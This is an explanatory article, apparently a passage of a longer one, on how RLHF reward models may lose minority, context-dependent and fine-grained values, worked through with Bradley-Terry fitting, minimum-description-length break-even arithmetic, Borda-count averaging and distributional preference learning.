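# Does a preference for simple value representations erase minority and fine-grained values?

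## What a reward model stores and what "simple" means

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude learn part of their behaviour from people's judgements of their replies. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect many of these judgements and use them to fit a reward model, a network that gives each reply a numerical score. They then train the assistant to write replies that score well. The reward model reduces a great variety of human reactions to one number per reply. Critics worry that this leaves out values that few people hold, values that matter only in some situations, and distinctions that a coarse score treats as ties.

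*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical company whose chatbot helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks its customers which replies they find helpful. Most of them are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so replies that omit it win most of the comparisons. Training then steers the chatbot away from mentioning the grant. Most users get slightly better answers, but the students who need the grant to afford college no longer hear about it from the chatbot.

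The loss of minority or fine-grained values could come from reducing judgements to a single score, which seems the obvious explanation, or from other causes that fit equally well. These causes call for different repairs, so it helps to follow the judgements through training one stage at a time.

### From comparisons to a policy

A reward model is trained on comparisons, in which an annotator reads a prompt and two candidate replies and marks the better one. Some annotators instead rate their preference on a scale, for instance an eight-point one running from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B. According to Lambert in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, developers still reduce these ratings to a binary signal before they fit the reward model. The winning reply need not be good, only better than the other in the annotator's judgment. *What Do People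 Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that a comparison also doesn't record the annotator's reason or the strength of the preference.

The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that maps its final internal state onto one number. That number absorbs a good deal. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with the annotator's culture and the design of the form. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

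P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two replies. A score difference of 1.1 gives a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.33), or about 0.75, and equal scores give 0.5. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every reply's score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Some developers have also tried to account for the strength of preferences. According to Lambert's *Reward Modeling*, the Llama 2 team required a wider score gap where annotators had a clearer preference, but the Llama 3 team dropped the idea after seeing diminishing improvements.

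Suppose that 80 of 100 customers prefer the reply without the Pell Grant. The best-fitting gap between the two replies' scores is the natural logarithm of 80/20, about 1.39, and the scores store nothing else about this preference. The gap would be the same if every customer picked the grant-free reply four times in five. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, say the standard method assumes this kind of uniformity and treats conflict between annotators as noise around a shared truth. They add that one comparison per annotator is not enough to distinguish a population of people who do not care from one with two camps that care intensely.

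The last stage trains the language model that users talk to, called the policy, to produce high-scoring replies. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from the model it started as. In Halpern and colleagues' idealised solution, the probability of a reply is proportional to its original probability times e^(β × score), where β sets how strongly training favours high scores. If the starting model wrote both college replies equally often, β = 1 gives odds of four to one, the same as among the customers. At β = 5 the odds are 4^5 to one, or 1,024 to one, so a preference that one customer in five holds appears in about one reply in a thousand.

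### Minority, context-dependent and fine-grained values

A minority preference is one that a smaller share of annotators hold consistently. The low-income applicants have one, since they pick the grant reply again when asked a second time.

A context-dependent value changes which reply is better only in certain situations. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) uses a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, who called a value judgement "basic" if it is supposed to hold in all conceivable circumstances and "non-basic" otherwise. Many comparisons, perhaps most, require non-basic judgements. For example, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether a doctor is asking.

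One person's preferences can also depend on context. In a case from *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026), an assistant has a stored note that its user accepts only single-origin pour-over coffee, and the user asks what to buy at a market stall. The assistant should suggest the pour-over if the user has enough credit on their wristband, and the house drip if they can afford only the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 picked the right reply in both situations when given four options, but when it wrote its own, it told the user with little credit to skip the urn and visit another shop. Across eight recent models, both written replies suited their situations in only 3.6% to 18.3% of the scored pairs. These are assistants with stored memories, so the result does not transfer directly to reward models. Still, the models usually failed to fit both replies to the context, even though the prompt described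 the situation and there were no other users to outvote this one.

A fine-grained value is a distinction between replies that a coarser description would treat as equal. For example, two solutions to a maths problem may match in length, tone and layout while one has a small error in the fourth line. *RightDiff* (2026) uses RM-Bench, a test set that combines subtle errors with polished presentation. A reward model does well on it only if its scores depend on substance rather than style.

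None of these properties implies another. Nearly everyone prefers the maths solution without the slip, so that fine-grained value is held by the majority. Reward models can still miss such values. *Open Rubric System* (2026) reports that some are right on more than 90% of easy pairs but on fewer than 50% of hard pairs, where the differences in content are subtle. Wanting to hear about the Pell Grant is a minority preference, but it takes only one short sentence to describe. Everybody might agree that doctors should get the technical answer.

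Not every distinction a reward model makes reflects a value. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) argues that reward models are oversensitive, giving different scores to equally good replies, and that these spurious gaps harm training. In such cases, a coarser score would lose detail that nobody cares about.

### Five meanings of "simple"

Simplicity pressure is anything in a model's design, training or compression that favours a shorter or smoother description over a more detailed one. A description can be short or smooth in several ways.

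| Sense of "simple" | What stays small | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Few bits | The length of the whole description in computer memory | A reward model squeezed into a smaller file |
| Few dimensions | The number of quantities on which replies or people can differ | A score that depends only on length and politeness |
| Smooth or easily learned function | The bends and exceptions in how the score responds to the text | "Longer is better" |
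| Short text | The number of words that state the values | A one-page list of principles |
| One score for everybody | The number of separate verdicts on a reply | The same score for rich and poor applicants |

A model can be simple in one sense and complex in another. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a reward model with about 27 billion weights, gives each reply a single score to represent everyone's opinion of it. The instruction "Mention grants to applicants from poor families" is short, but a single score can't reflect it unless the prompt includes the applicant's income.

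Relaxing a limit does not always help, either. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) splits a reward model's excess error into a part due to the embedding (the list of numbers that represents each reply) and a remainder it calls agreement cost. On several sets of human judgements, the embedding part fell and the agreement cost rose as the number of dimensions grew, so the total may be lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

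Some compact descriptions also keep context well. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features*, consider a robot that can ignore a nearby stove until it becomes hot. The stove then matters more, but the preference for safety over efficiency stays the same. When they modelled the lasting preference separately from the changing importance of each feature, their method needed a tenth as many comparisons from simulated users to reach the same accuracy. A context-dependent value is simpler to represent when situations share most of a reward function than when each needs its own.

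### Four ways a value goes missing

The Pell Grant might have dropped out of the chatbot's advice because none of the candidate replies mentioned it. These replies normally come from a language model, and annotators can choose only among the ones they are shown. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people want a reply that affirms their faith and others want a secular one, but the data can reveal this only if both kinds are on offer. They surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and ran 21 language models on the same everyday prompts. People's choices varied more widely than the models' replies. In ordinary sets of four candidates, at least one reply expressed traditional values, such as religious belief, in 15% of cases on average, and at least one expressed survival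 values, meaning economic and physical security, in 30%. Asking a model to write four replies together that represent diverse values raised these figures to 60% and 53%. If the grant was lost at this stage, a larger reward model would not have helped, because its training data contained no reply that mentioned the grant.

A reward model can also miss a value because it never receives the information the value depends on. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for information that affects an annotator's judgement but does not reach the reward model, such as family income in their example. A network of any size will give rich and poor applicants the same score if it receives the same text from both. More information about the person or the situation helps. Pitis and colleagues found that a model can infer a useful profile of a user from as few as 16 to 32 of that user's choices.

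Some disagreements remain even when everyone has full information, and a value can then be represented but outvoted. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair of replies. In one example, the prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and annotators split between a 356-word reply and a 53-word one. Annotators were divided on more than 30% of the examples, mostly because of taste or an ambiguous request and seldom because of annotator error. Reward models gave the favoured reply about as large a lead on these pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed, even after training on every individual label.

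A reply can lose in this way without being unpopular. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three replies to a prompt as acceptable or not. For 79% of the 107 prompts, a majority accepted at least one reply besides the winner. Their example is the date of Malaysia's independence. Both 1957 (the Federation of Malaya) and 1963 (the formation of Malaysia) are defensible, but a single target keeps only one. The percentage is rough because each prompt had three judges, so two people made a majority.

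One score for everybody is a kind of simplicity, and it means somebody has to lose when people conflict, but who loses depends on how the votes are counted. If each low-income customer gets five votes, the tally in the college example moves from 80 against 20 to 80 against 100. The grant reply now scores higher, with no weights added to the model. Even unlimited capacity does not prevent the minority from being outvoted, since Siththaranjan and colleagues derived their results about averaging for a reward function that could take any value on any reply.

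Other values drop out because representing them would require too complex a reward function. For example, annotators might compare replies of 50, 150 and 350 words, where the 150-word reply contains a mistake. They all rank the longest first, the shortest second and the faulty one last. If a Bradley-Terry reward is a fixed weight times length, the best-fitting weight is about 0.73 per hundred words, because two of the three comparisons favour the longer reply. The faulty reply therefore scores 0.73 above the sound short one, which predicts that 68% of people prefer it, when in fact none do. The mistake is present in the text, but a score that is linear in length cannot rank the middle-length reply last. A score that dips at 150 words can produce the right order with length still the only feature, so in this case the error comes from the linear form rather than the number of dimensions.

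Halpern and colleagues present a general theorem of this kind, due to Ge and co-authors. For a broad family of fitting methods that includes Bradley-Terry, a reward that is linear in fixed features can rank two replies the wrong way round even when every annotator prefers the same one and the learner has everyone's complete preferences. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens in real reward models. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) offers a hint. They fitted ten language models to a standard set of comparisons, and the best scored 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding four measurements (length, signs of refusal, toxicity, and similarity to the prompt) raised the best result to 0.84. All four describe text the models already had, which suggests that the models were not using some of the information in it, although a toxicity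 score may also bring in knowledge from outside the comparisons.

Only this last kind of loss is strictly erasure by simplicity. To demonstrate it, a study has to show that annotators had the relevant replies to compare and that the reward model's input contained the information they based their judgements on. It also has to rule out outvoting, by showing either that most annotators share the value or that the model keeps a separate score for the people who hold it. Then it has to relax only the simplicity constraint, allowing more bits, more dimensions or a less smooth function on the same data, and find that the value comes back.

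Pooled accuracy cannot show whether a reward model has stored each group's preferences correctly. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups correctly predicts 50% overall, but its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

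## When an exception is worth its description length

A learner that favours short descriptions can still store a minority preference if doing so shortens the total description. Under the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, the learner chooses the model that minimises the bits needed to state the model plus the bits needed to state the data with its help. An exception for a minority adds bits to the model and saves bits on the data, so the learner keeps it only if it saves more than it adds.

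### Counting bits

Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, starts with three sequences of 10,000 binary digits. The first repeats 0001, so a one-line program can print it. The second comes from tossing a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the sequence will reproduce it. The third has no obvious pattern, but it contains about four 0s for every 1, which is enough to shorten it to roughly 7,200 digits.

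Preference data resemble the third sequence. No rule predicts every judgement, but it helps to know that reply A usually wins. In a two-part code, a sender first transmits a hypothesis H, such as "A wins 80% of the time", and then transmits the judgements D in a code built on that hypothesis. MDL selects the hypothesis with the smallest total:

total length = L(H) + L(D given H)

The second term arises because short codewords are scarce. The receiver must be able to tell where one codeword stops and the next begins, so no codeword may be the beginning of another. If 0 stands for one outcome, every other codeword must start with 1, so 0 uses up half of the possibilities. A two-digit codeword uses up a quarter, and a codeword of L digits uses up 2^(−L). Messages are shortest on average when each outcome's share of the possibilities equals its probability p, which gives p = 2^(−L), or L = −log2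 p. For example, the codewords 0, 10 and 11 are optimal for probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Probabilities that aren't powers of 1/2 give fractional lengths, but the sender can encode a long run of judgements as one message, and rounding then adds at most one bit in total.

If the hypothesis gives A a probability of 0.8, a judgement for A takes 0.32 bits to encode and a judgement for B takes 2.32. The average is 0.72 bits, compared with 1 bit for a sender with no idea which reply will win. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model maximises the probability of the recorded choices, which is the same as minimising the length of this second part of the code. Standard training does not explicitly penalise the length of the first part.

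The first part adds to the description length because a number such as 0.8 takes bits to state. In 10,000 comparisons, A can win anywhere from 0 to 10,000 times, and singling out one of these counts takes about 13.3 bits. Most of that precision is unnecessary, since chance alone shifts an observed rate by an amount on the order of 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. About √N values are enough, and picking one of them takes (1/2) log2 N bits, or about 6.6 here. Grünwald gives this, plus a small constant, as the usual number of bits for each extra parameter in a well-behaved statistical model. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) derives the same leading term for a single unknown rate from a more modern version of the theory.

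### The break-even rule

Let s be the average number of bits that an exception saves per comparison, and C the number of bits that it adds to the model. The exception shortens the total description if

N × s > C

so it breaks even at N = C / s. The savings grow in proportion to the data, while the cost stays fixed or grows only as fast as a logarithm.

Suppose students ask the college chatbot for advice and always mention their family's income, so it is part of the reward model's input. Reply A leaves out the Pell Grant and reply B includes it. Better-off students supply 90% of the judgements and choose A with probability 0.8. Low-income students supply the other 10% and choose A with probability 0.3. The pooled probability of choosing A is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75.

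Encoding a judgement with rate p takes an average of H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p) bits. With one rate for everybody, the average is H(0.75) = 0.811 bits. With separate rates, it is 0.9 × H(0.8) + 0.1 × H(0.3) = 0.738 bits, a saving of about 0.073 bits per judgement. The split breaks even at roughly 35 judgements, when it has saved 2.57 bits and the extra parameter needs 2.56. If the low-income students supply only 1% of the judgements, the pooled rate is 0.795, the saving falls to about 0.0083 bits per judgement, and the split needs nearly 550 judgements to break even.

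Both figures are optimistic. The formula for a parameter's description length omits a constant, and one extra bit would raise the 35 to about 53. More importantly, the learner must specify whom the exception covers. If income is one of 1,000 attributes on which the learner could have split the data, naming it takes another 10 bits, and the break-even points become about 190 and 1,860 comparisons. Recognising a group that shows only through scattered cues in people's wording could take far more bits. The table includes a total description length of 1,000 bits, about the size of a sentence of plain text in a computer file. Its last row adds a group that leans the same way as the majority, but less strongly.

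| Group's share of judgements | Group's rate of choosing A | Bits saved per comparison | Break-even for one parameter | Break-even for 1,000 bits | Group's own judgements at 1,000 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 | 0.073 | 35 | 13,600 | 1,360 |
| 1% | 0.3 | 0.0083 | 550 | 120,600 | 1,210 |
| 10% | 0.7 | 0.0036 | 1,450 | 276,400 | 27,600 |

The mild disagreement in the last row needs about twenty times as much data as the reversal in the first, although the groups are the same size. Fine-grained values often produce mild disagreements, because they change how often people choose a reply without changing which one they usually choose. Dropping the exception also does less harm in this case, because the pooled rate of 0.79 makes the model overconfident about the group but still right about which reply the group tends to prefer.

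The last column shows that a group's share matters less than the number of judgements it supplies. One of the two groups that prefer B has ten times the share of the other, but each needs between 1,200 and 1,400 judgements of its own to offset the 1,000 bits needed to describe an exception. Each judgement from such a group can save at most about 0.84 bits, however large the majority is. A group that has supplied 1,000 judgements therefore can't offset those 1,000 bits, even if the majority supplies millions more.

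If the group keeps its share of the data as the dataset grows, the threshold for an exception falls quickly. With the same preferences and an exception that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the smallest group that justifies one makes up about 14.5% of the data at 10,000 comparisons, 1.2% at 100,000 and 0.12% at a million. MDL drops values that are both rare relative to the amount of data and long to describe.

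The same arithmetic applies to values that depend on context, not just to those of a group of people. For example, the 10% could be prompts in which a doctor is asking. But the learner's input must contain something that distinguishes the exceptional cases, since otherwise the learner cannot encode the exception, however many bits it uses.

### Who bears the cost before break-even

In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) state the proposition that a rule that saves Δ bits on a share π of inputs improves expected performance by only about π × Δ bits per example. They warn that this average can hide a large improvement on a rare kind of input.

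The 1% group illustrates the warning. A model with one rate for everybody always predicts A, which matches 30% of the low-income students' choices. Adding the exception makes it predict B for them, which matches 70%. The overall agreement rate rises from 79.5% to 79.9%. A developer who looked only at the overall figure could easily dismiss the change as noise, even though agreement for these students improved by 40 points.

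There is still good reason to wait for more data before adding an exception. A 10% group supplies only three or four of 35 comparisons. People who choose A 80% of the time would pick it at most once in three judgments in about one case in ten, so a single A from three members is weak evidence that the group's preference differs. A learner that tried 1,000 attributes on such small samples would find around a hundred false exceptions. Grünwald makes the same point about curve fitting, where a flexible curve can pass through every point in a small sample and still predict new points badly.

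He also denies that MDL assumes a simple world. MDL is a strategy for small samples, and it chooses more complex models as the data grow. His example is a learner that fits polynomials to an exponential curve, which no polynomial matches exactly. As the sample grows, MDL selects polynomials of higher degree. On this reading, an exception is missing because there are not yet enough data for it to shorten the total description, which is not evidence about whether the group's preference is real or important.

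That defence concerns prediction, and the number of bits a wrong prediction adds is unrelated to the harm it does. If two groups have the same size and the same rates, missing one group's preference about typefaces adds exactly as many bits to the sum L(H) + L(D given H) as missing the other's preference about financial aid.

### The description length of a network

The description length C is easy to calculate for a table of rates and much harder for a neural network. Counting weights gives the wrong answer, because many settings of the weights produce the same behaviour. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) proves that such models have a two-part code whose overhead grows as λ log N, where λ is smaller than half the number of parameters. For example, if one of two parameters has no effect on the output, λ is 1/2 and the pair adds no more overhead than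 a single ordinary parameter. An exception may therefore take fewer bits to describe in a network than the number of weights involved suggests.

Prequential coding, short for "predictive sequential", avoids counting weights altogether. Donoway and colleagues explain it with two people, Alice and Bob, who start with identical copies of a network and agree on how to train it. Both have the inputs, but only Alice has the labels, which in this setting would be the annotators' choices. The procedure runs as follows:

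1. Alice encodes the first label using the probabilities that the untrained network gives, and sends it to Bob.
2. Both train their copies on that label, so the copies remain identical.
3. Alice encodes the second label with the updated network, and they continue in this way to the end of the data.

Bob ends up with the trained network without Alice sending any weights. The early labels took more bits than the later ones because the network was still predicting badly. The finished network's description length is the number of extra bits sent, beyond what it would have needed for the same labels. Suppose a network averages 0.90 bits per judgement over the first hundred judgements and 0.80 over the second hundred, then settles at 0.72. Its description length is 100 × (0.90 − 0.72) + 100 × (0.80 − 0.72) = 26 bits.

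By this measure, a rule is simple if the network learns it from few examples. Grünwald reports that, for well-behaved statistical models, predicting each item from the previous ones takes about (1/2) log2 N extra bits per parameter, which agrees with the earlier formula. The measure also depends on the order of the data and the training method, so the same exception can have different description lengths for two networks.

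### A test with coloured digits

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested whether neural networks switch from simple to complex rules at the amount of data that MDL predicts. They treat the learner as choosing the predictor p that minimises

L(p) + N × D(p)

Here L(p) is the predictor's description length, and D(p), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average number of extra bits per label needed to encode labels with the predictor instead of the true probabilities. A complex predictor becomes preferable to a simple one when N exceeds the difference in L divided by the difference in D. This is the break-even rule, with C as the difference in L and s as the difference in D.

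The task, adapted from a benchmark called Colored MNIST, was to tell whether a handwritten digit is below five. Each image carried up to three clues: the digit's shape, its colour (red or green), and a watermark made of 32 binary pixels down the right-hand edge. The images belonged to two "environments" with opposite colour schemes, so high digits were red in one and green in the other. Each environment also had its own set of watermarks, so a network that had memorised which watermarks belonged to which environment could work out which colour indicated a high digit.

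In scenario A there were no watermarks, and three quarters of the images came from one environment. Colour alone gave the right answer 75% of the time, while shape always gave it but was harder to learn. MDL predicts that a learner will rely on colour when data are scarce and on shape when they are plentiful.

In scenario B the two environments were equally common, so colour alone was useless. Because 15% of the labels were flipped, shape could be right at most 85% of the time. Colour and watermark together always predicted the label, but to use them a network had to learn 100 arbitrary patterns, 50 for each environment. The learner is predicted to rely on shape at moderate N and switch to the watermarks at large N.

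To estimate the description length of each rule, Marty and colleagues shuffled all the other clues, trained networks on the result and added up the prequential code lengths. Retraining after every image would have taken too long, so they retrained at increasing dataset sizes. To test how much networks relied on each clue, they trained separate networks on the original images and measured how much accuracy fell when they shuffled that clue across the test images.

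In both scenarios the networks switched clues at about the predicted dataset size. When the researchers made colour less reliable, the networks stopped using it at smaller dataset sizes, and when there were more watermarks to memorise, the networks needed more data before they started using them. Across all these variants, the correlation between predicted and observed switching points was 0.976. The main discrepancy was that the networks changed gradually and used a mixture of clues around the switching point, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch because each of its candidate predictors uses separate clues.

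### From digits to preferences

Scenario B resembles the problem of minority preferences. Low-income students interpret the omission of the Pell Grant differently from other students, just as red means a high digit in one environment and a low digit in the other. The watermark corresponds to whatever in the prompt reveals who is asking. A network with too little data to learn the watermarks treats all images alike, even though every image has one.

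Marty and colleagues regard this as a benefit because the watermarks would be useless in a new environment, so a network that ignores them performs better when the environment changes. They suggest that limiting the training data could serve as a safeguard. For minority preferences, the same mechanism is a drawback because the rule that depends on the environment is the one worth learning. In Scenario A, a network that takes the shortcut of relying on the majority's colour scheme is right on 75% of all images but wrong on every image from the smaller environment.

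The break-even arithmetic applies to any reward model that minimises total description length, because a comparison is a label with two possible values. That reward models behave this way is an inference. The experiments used small networks, with two hidden layers of 256 units, to classify images of 32 by 32 pixels. The clues were separate by design, and some predicted the label perfectly. In a real prompt, income may show through vocabulary, the choice of college and the question itself, which are all weak signs and depend on one another. Marty and colleagues expect a learner in that situation to blend clues, so an exception would not appear at any single moment. Donoway and colleagues also list preference optimisation among the methods their framework does not yet cover.

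Another difference is that Marty and colleagues started their networks from random weights, whereas a reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model. They argue that pretraining stores structure in the weights, which lowers the description length of complex rules and lets a model learn them from less data. They did not test this, but Donoway and colleagues report a related effect in arithmetic. First teaching a model a skill such as multiplication in another notation cut the information it needed for the target task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

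If recognising the 1% group took 10 to 100 bits instead of 1,000, break-even would come at about 1,200 to 12,100 comparisons, down from 120,600. Pretraining already gives a language model the concepts of a low-income family and the Pell Grant's purpose, so it may need only a few examples to connect them. The reduction is probably smaller for a group whose concerns seldom appear in the pretraining text, because more of the information needed to recognise it would have to come from the group's own judgements. Such a group is also likely to be rare in the preference data.

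Some values also take longer to describe because no compact rule covers them. One sentence can state that a robot should keep away from a stove when it is hot. A custom of 100 unrelated cases resembles the watermarks, since a learner has to see each case before it can store it. Donoway and colleagues use a standard result from probability to show how slow this learning is. If the 100 cases are equally common, a learner needs about 519 random examples on average to see them all.

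### The choice of code

Every figure for C depends on the language used to encode the learner's hypotheses. Grünwald acknowledges that a hypothesis can be very long in one code and short in another. A designer who expects preferences to vary with income could include in the code a single bit that means "use separate rates for low-income students". The exception would then take one bit plus a parameter, and for the 10% group it would save as many bits as it uses at about 53 comparisons. In a code that has to build the concept of income out of individual words, the same exception could take thousands of bits, even though the group and its judgements are identical.

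The designer has to choose the code before seeing the data, since otherwise any dataset could have a one-bit description. For many families of models, the choice of code stops mattering once there are enough data, provided the code gives the correct hypothesis a finite length. But the amount of data needed depends on the code, and a small group may never supply that much.

Grünwald answers the charge of arbitrariness with "refined" MDL, which uses the code with the smallest worst-case overhead and favors no hypothesis within a model in advance. This works well for choosing between a few regular models, such as one with a single rate and one with two, but it does not settle which groupings of people to include among the models. When the list of models is very long or infinite, the designer again needs a code for its entries, and some groupings will get shorter codes than others. Grünwald and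 Roos describe a later version that makes such preferences explicit through a "luckiness function", which the designer uses to give some hypotheses more weight in advance.

A code can also allow for exceptions from the start. *Discovering outstanding subgroup lists for numeric targets using MDL* (2020) describes models that consist of a default distribution followed by subgroups whose numbers deviate from it. The default stays fixed at the overall distribution, so a subgroup must differ substantially from the whole population to be included. Applied to the 10% group of low-income students, this model would use a rate of 0.3 for the group and keep 0.75 for everyone else. That would save 0.064 bits per comparison, most of the 0.073 that two freely fitted rates would save. The developer would also get a readable list of the groups that the model treats differently, which a reward model's weights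 do not provide.

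## How one score averages over people who disagree

A learner can store an exception only if its input shows when the exception applies. Suppose students who ask the college chatbot for advice no longer mention their family's income. As before, better-off students supply 90% of the judgements and choose reply A, which leaves out the Pell Grant, 80% of the time. Low-income students supply the other 10% and choose A 30% of the time. The reward model receives the same text from both groups, and A wins 75% of the comparisons overall.

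If the model gives A a probability q of winning, its average training loss is

−0.75 log q − 0.25 log(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 0.75. More comparisons or more weights can bring the model closer to 0.75, but they cannot make 0.75 the right figure for either group.

Income has become hidden context, a term that Siththaranjan and colleagues use broadly. It covers the annotator's identity, the standard they were applying, the day of the week, and the random errors that make one person's choices inconsistent. A single score has to average over all of these.

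### The score ranks replies by Borda count

The averaging follows the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. A reply's Borda count is its average probability of beating each of the other candidates. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to preferences with hidden context ranks replies by their Borda counts, if it can give any reply any score. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying identity to Ernst Zermelo and give a short proof.

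At the best fit, a small change to one reply's score cannot reduce the loss, so the derivative of the loss with respect to that score is zero. For reply y, this condition works out as

average over rivals z of σ(r_y − r_z) = average over rivals z of P(y preferred to z)

where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula. The right-hand side is y's Borda count. The left-hand side depends on y only through its score r_y, and it rises whenever r_y rises. The set of rivals is the same for every reply if each reply also counts as its own rival, which adds one half to both sides. A reply with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher score.

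Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three options, here called X, Y and Z.

| Option | Value to annotators | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 for 60% of them, 0 for the rest | 6 | 0.57 |
| Y | 3 for 90% of them, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| Z | 2 for everyone | 2 | 0.33 |

X beats each of the others by 60% to 40%, and its average value is more than twice Y's. Y still ranks first because it beats Z by 90% to 10%. Y's fitted score is about 0.15 higher than X's, which predicts that 54% of annotators prefer Y to X, when 60% actually prefer X.

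The order also depends on which options the developers compare and how often. If Z came up less than two-thirds as often as each of the others, X would rank first, even though nobody's preferences had changed. This matters for language models, which tend to produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Procaccia and co-authors that adding a near-copy of one reply can change the scores of unrelated replies. Giving less weight to replies that have many similar ones removes the problem, but somebody first has to decide which replies count as similar.

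Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. In the example, X would move into first place if just over a sixth of its supporters claimed to prefer Z to Y.

Borda count can protect a minority, as it does here for the 40% who get nothing from X while the majority loves it. Halpern and colleagues explain that the rule favours broadly acceptable replies over those with narrower but deeper support. A minority that strongly dislikes the majority's favourite may therefore benefit, but one with a favourite of its own usually won't, especially if most people dislike that reply.

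Many developers lose even this protection, because they collect several judgements of each pair and keep only the majority's verdict. According to Halpern and colleagues, fitting scores to such labels ranks replies by the number of head-to-head contests they win (the Copeland rule). X wins both of its contests, so it comes first. Majority labels also exaggerate agreement. If 75% of people prefer A, a majority of three judges prefers it 84% of the time, and a majority of nine does so 95% of the time. Developers therefore discard most of the votes for the grant before they fit a reward model, and using a larger model cannot recover them.

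### How strong preferences lose their weight

In the college example, the grant matters far more to the students who need it than its omission matters to everyone else. Suppose that 90% of people favour A by 0.4 points and 10% favour B by 4 points, and that each person chooses by the Bradley-Terry rule from their own scores. The pooled probability of choosing A is

0.9 × σ(0.4) + 0.1 × σ(−4) = 0.9 × 0.599 + 0.1 × 0.018 ≈ 0.54

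The fitted score is therefore higher for A by about 0.16, but the average of people's own scores is higher for B by 0.04, since 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 4 = −0.04.

The two disagree because the logistic curve flattens out. A preference ten times as strong moves a person's choice rate only about five times as far from 50%, and someone who already picks B almost every time can't show a stronger preference. If the minority favoured B by 40 points instead of 4, the pooled rate would still be about 0.54. Even with preferences of unlimited strength, the minority would need to make up about 16.5% of the judges for B to come out ahead.

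The comparisons still carry some information about how strong preferences are, because people with mild preferences choose inconsistently. If everyone always picked the reply they liked better, A would win 90% of the comparisons. Because choices are inconsistent, *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) can reach less pessimistic conclusions than earlier voting theory. It defines distortion as the average utility of the best possible policy divided by the average utility of the policy that training produces.

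No algorithm can always recover average utility from pooled comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two populations in which option A is worth 0 to everyone. In the first, option B is worth 3 to half of the people and −1 to the other half, so its average is 1. In the second, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, so its average is −1. In both populations, half of the people prefer A and half prefer B, so even unlimited comparisons would look the same.

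The theory of distortion gives a rough idea of how much of the loss comes from the single score and how much from the missing information. Halpern and colleagues report bounds for utilities between 0 and 1, with a parameter η for how reliably people choose the option they value more. When η is large, the worst-case distortion of a Bradley-Terry score is at least about η. But if each annotator supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee less than about η/2, so much of the worst case remains even without a score. Under mild conditions, asking each annotator for two comparisons instead of one can reveal how the population divides, because it shows which preferences go together.

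Average utility isn't obviously the right target, though. It requires a common scale for how strongly different people feel, and it lets a few people with extreme preferences decide the outcome. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to such a group could be dangerous. The flattening that overrides low-income students' preferences also limits that group's influence.

### Scoring the spread of opinion

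Instead of one number, a reward model could output a range. In distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, each reply gets a probability distribution over scores. One version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and predicts

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide spread pulls the prediction towards 0.5. A second version divides the probability among ten score levels. In both, the spread stands for disagreement that would remain with unlimited data, as opposed to uncertainty from having too few comparisons.

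The first test used artificial options numbered from 0 to 1. All the judges valued an option below 0.8 at its number. An option of 0.8 or more was worth twice its number to half of the judges and nothing to the others, so its average value was still its number. Ordinary scores followed Borda count, so these contested options scored much lower than their average values warranted. By definition, Borda count ranks a contested option with an average value of 0.9 level with an uncontested one worth 0.4. The distributional models gave the contested options a wide spread, as intended.

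The second test used HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which annotators judged some pairs of replies for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Reward models trained on the combined data applied the right standard to each kind of prompt, because harmful requests were easy to recognise. A single score per reply could reflect two conflicting standards as long as the prompt showed which one applied. The researchers then had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard, so that the prompt no longer showed which standard applied.

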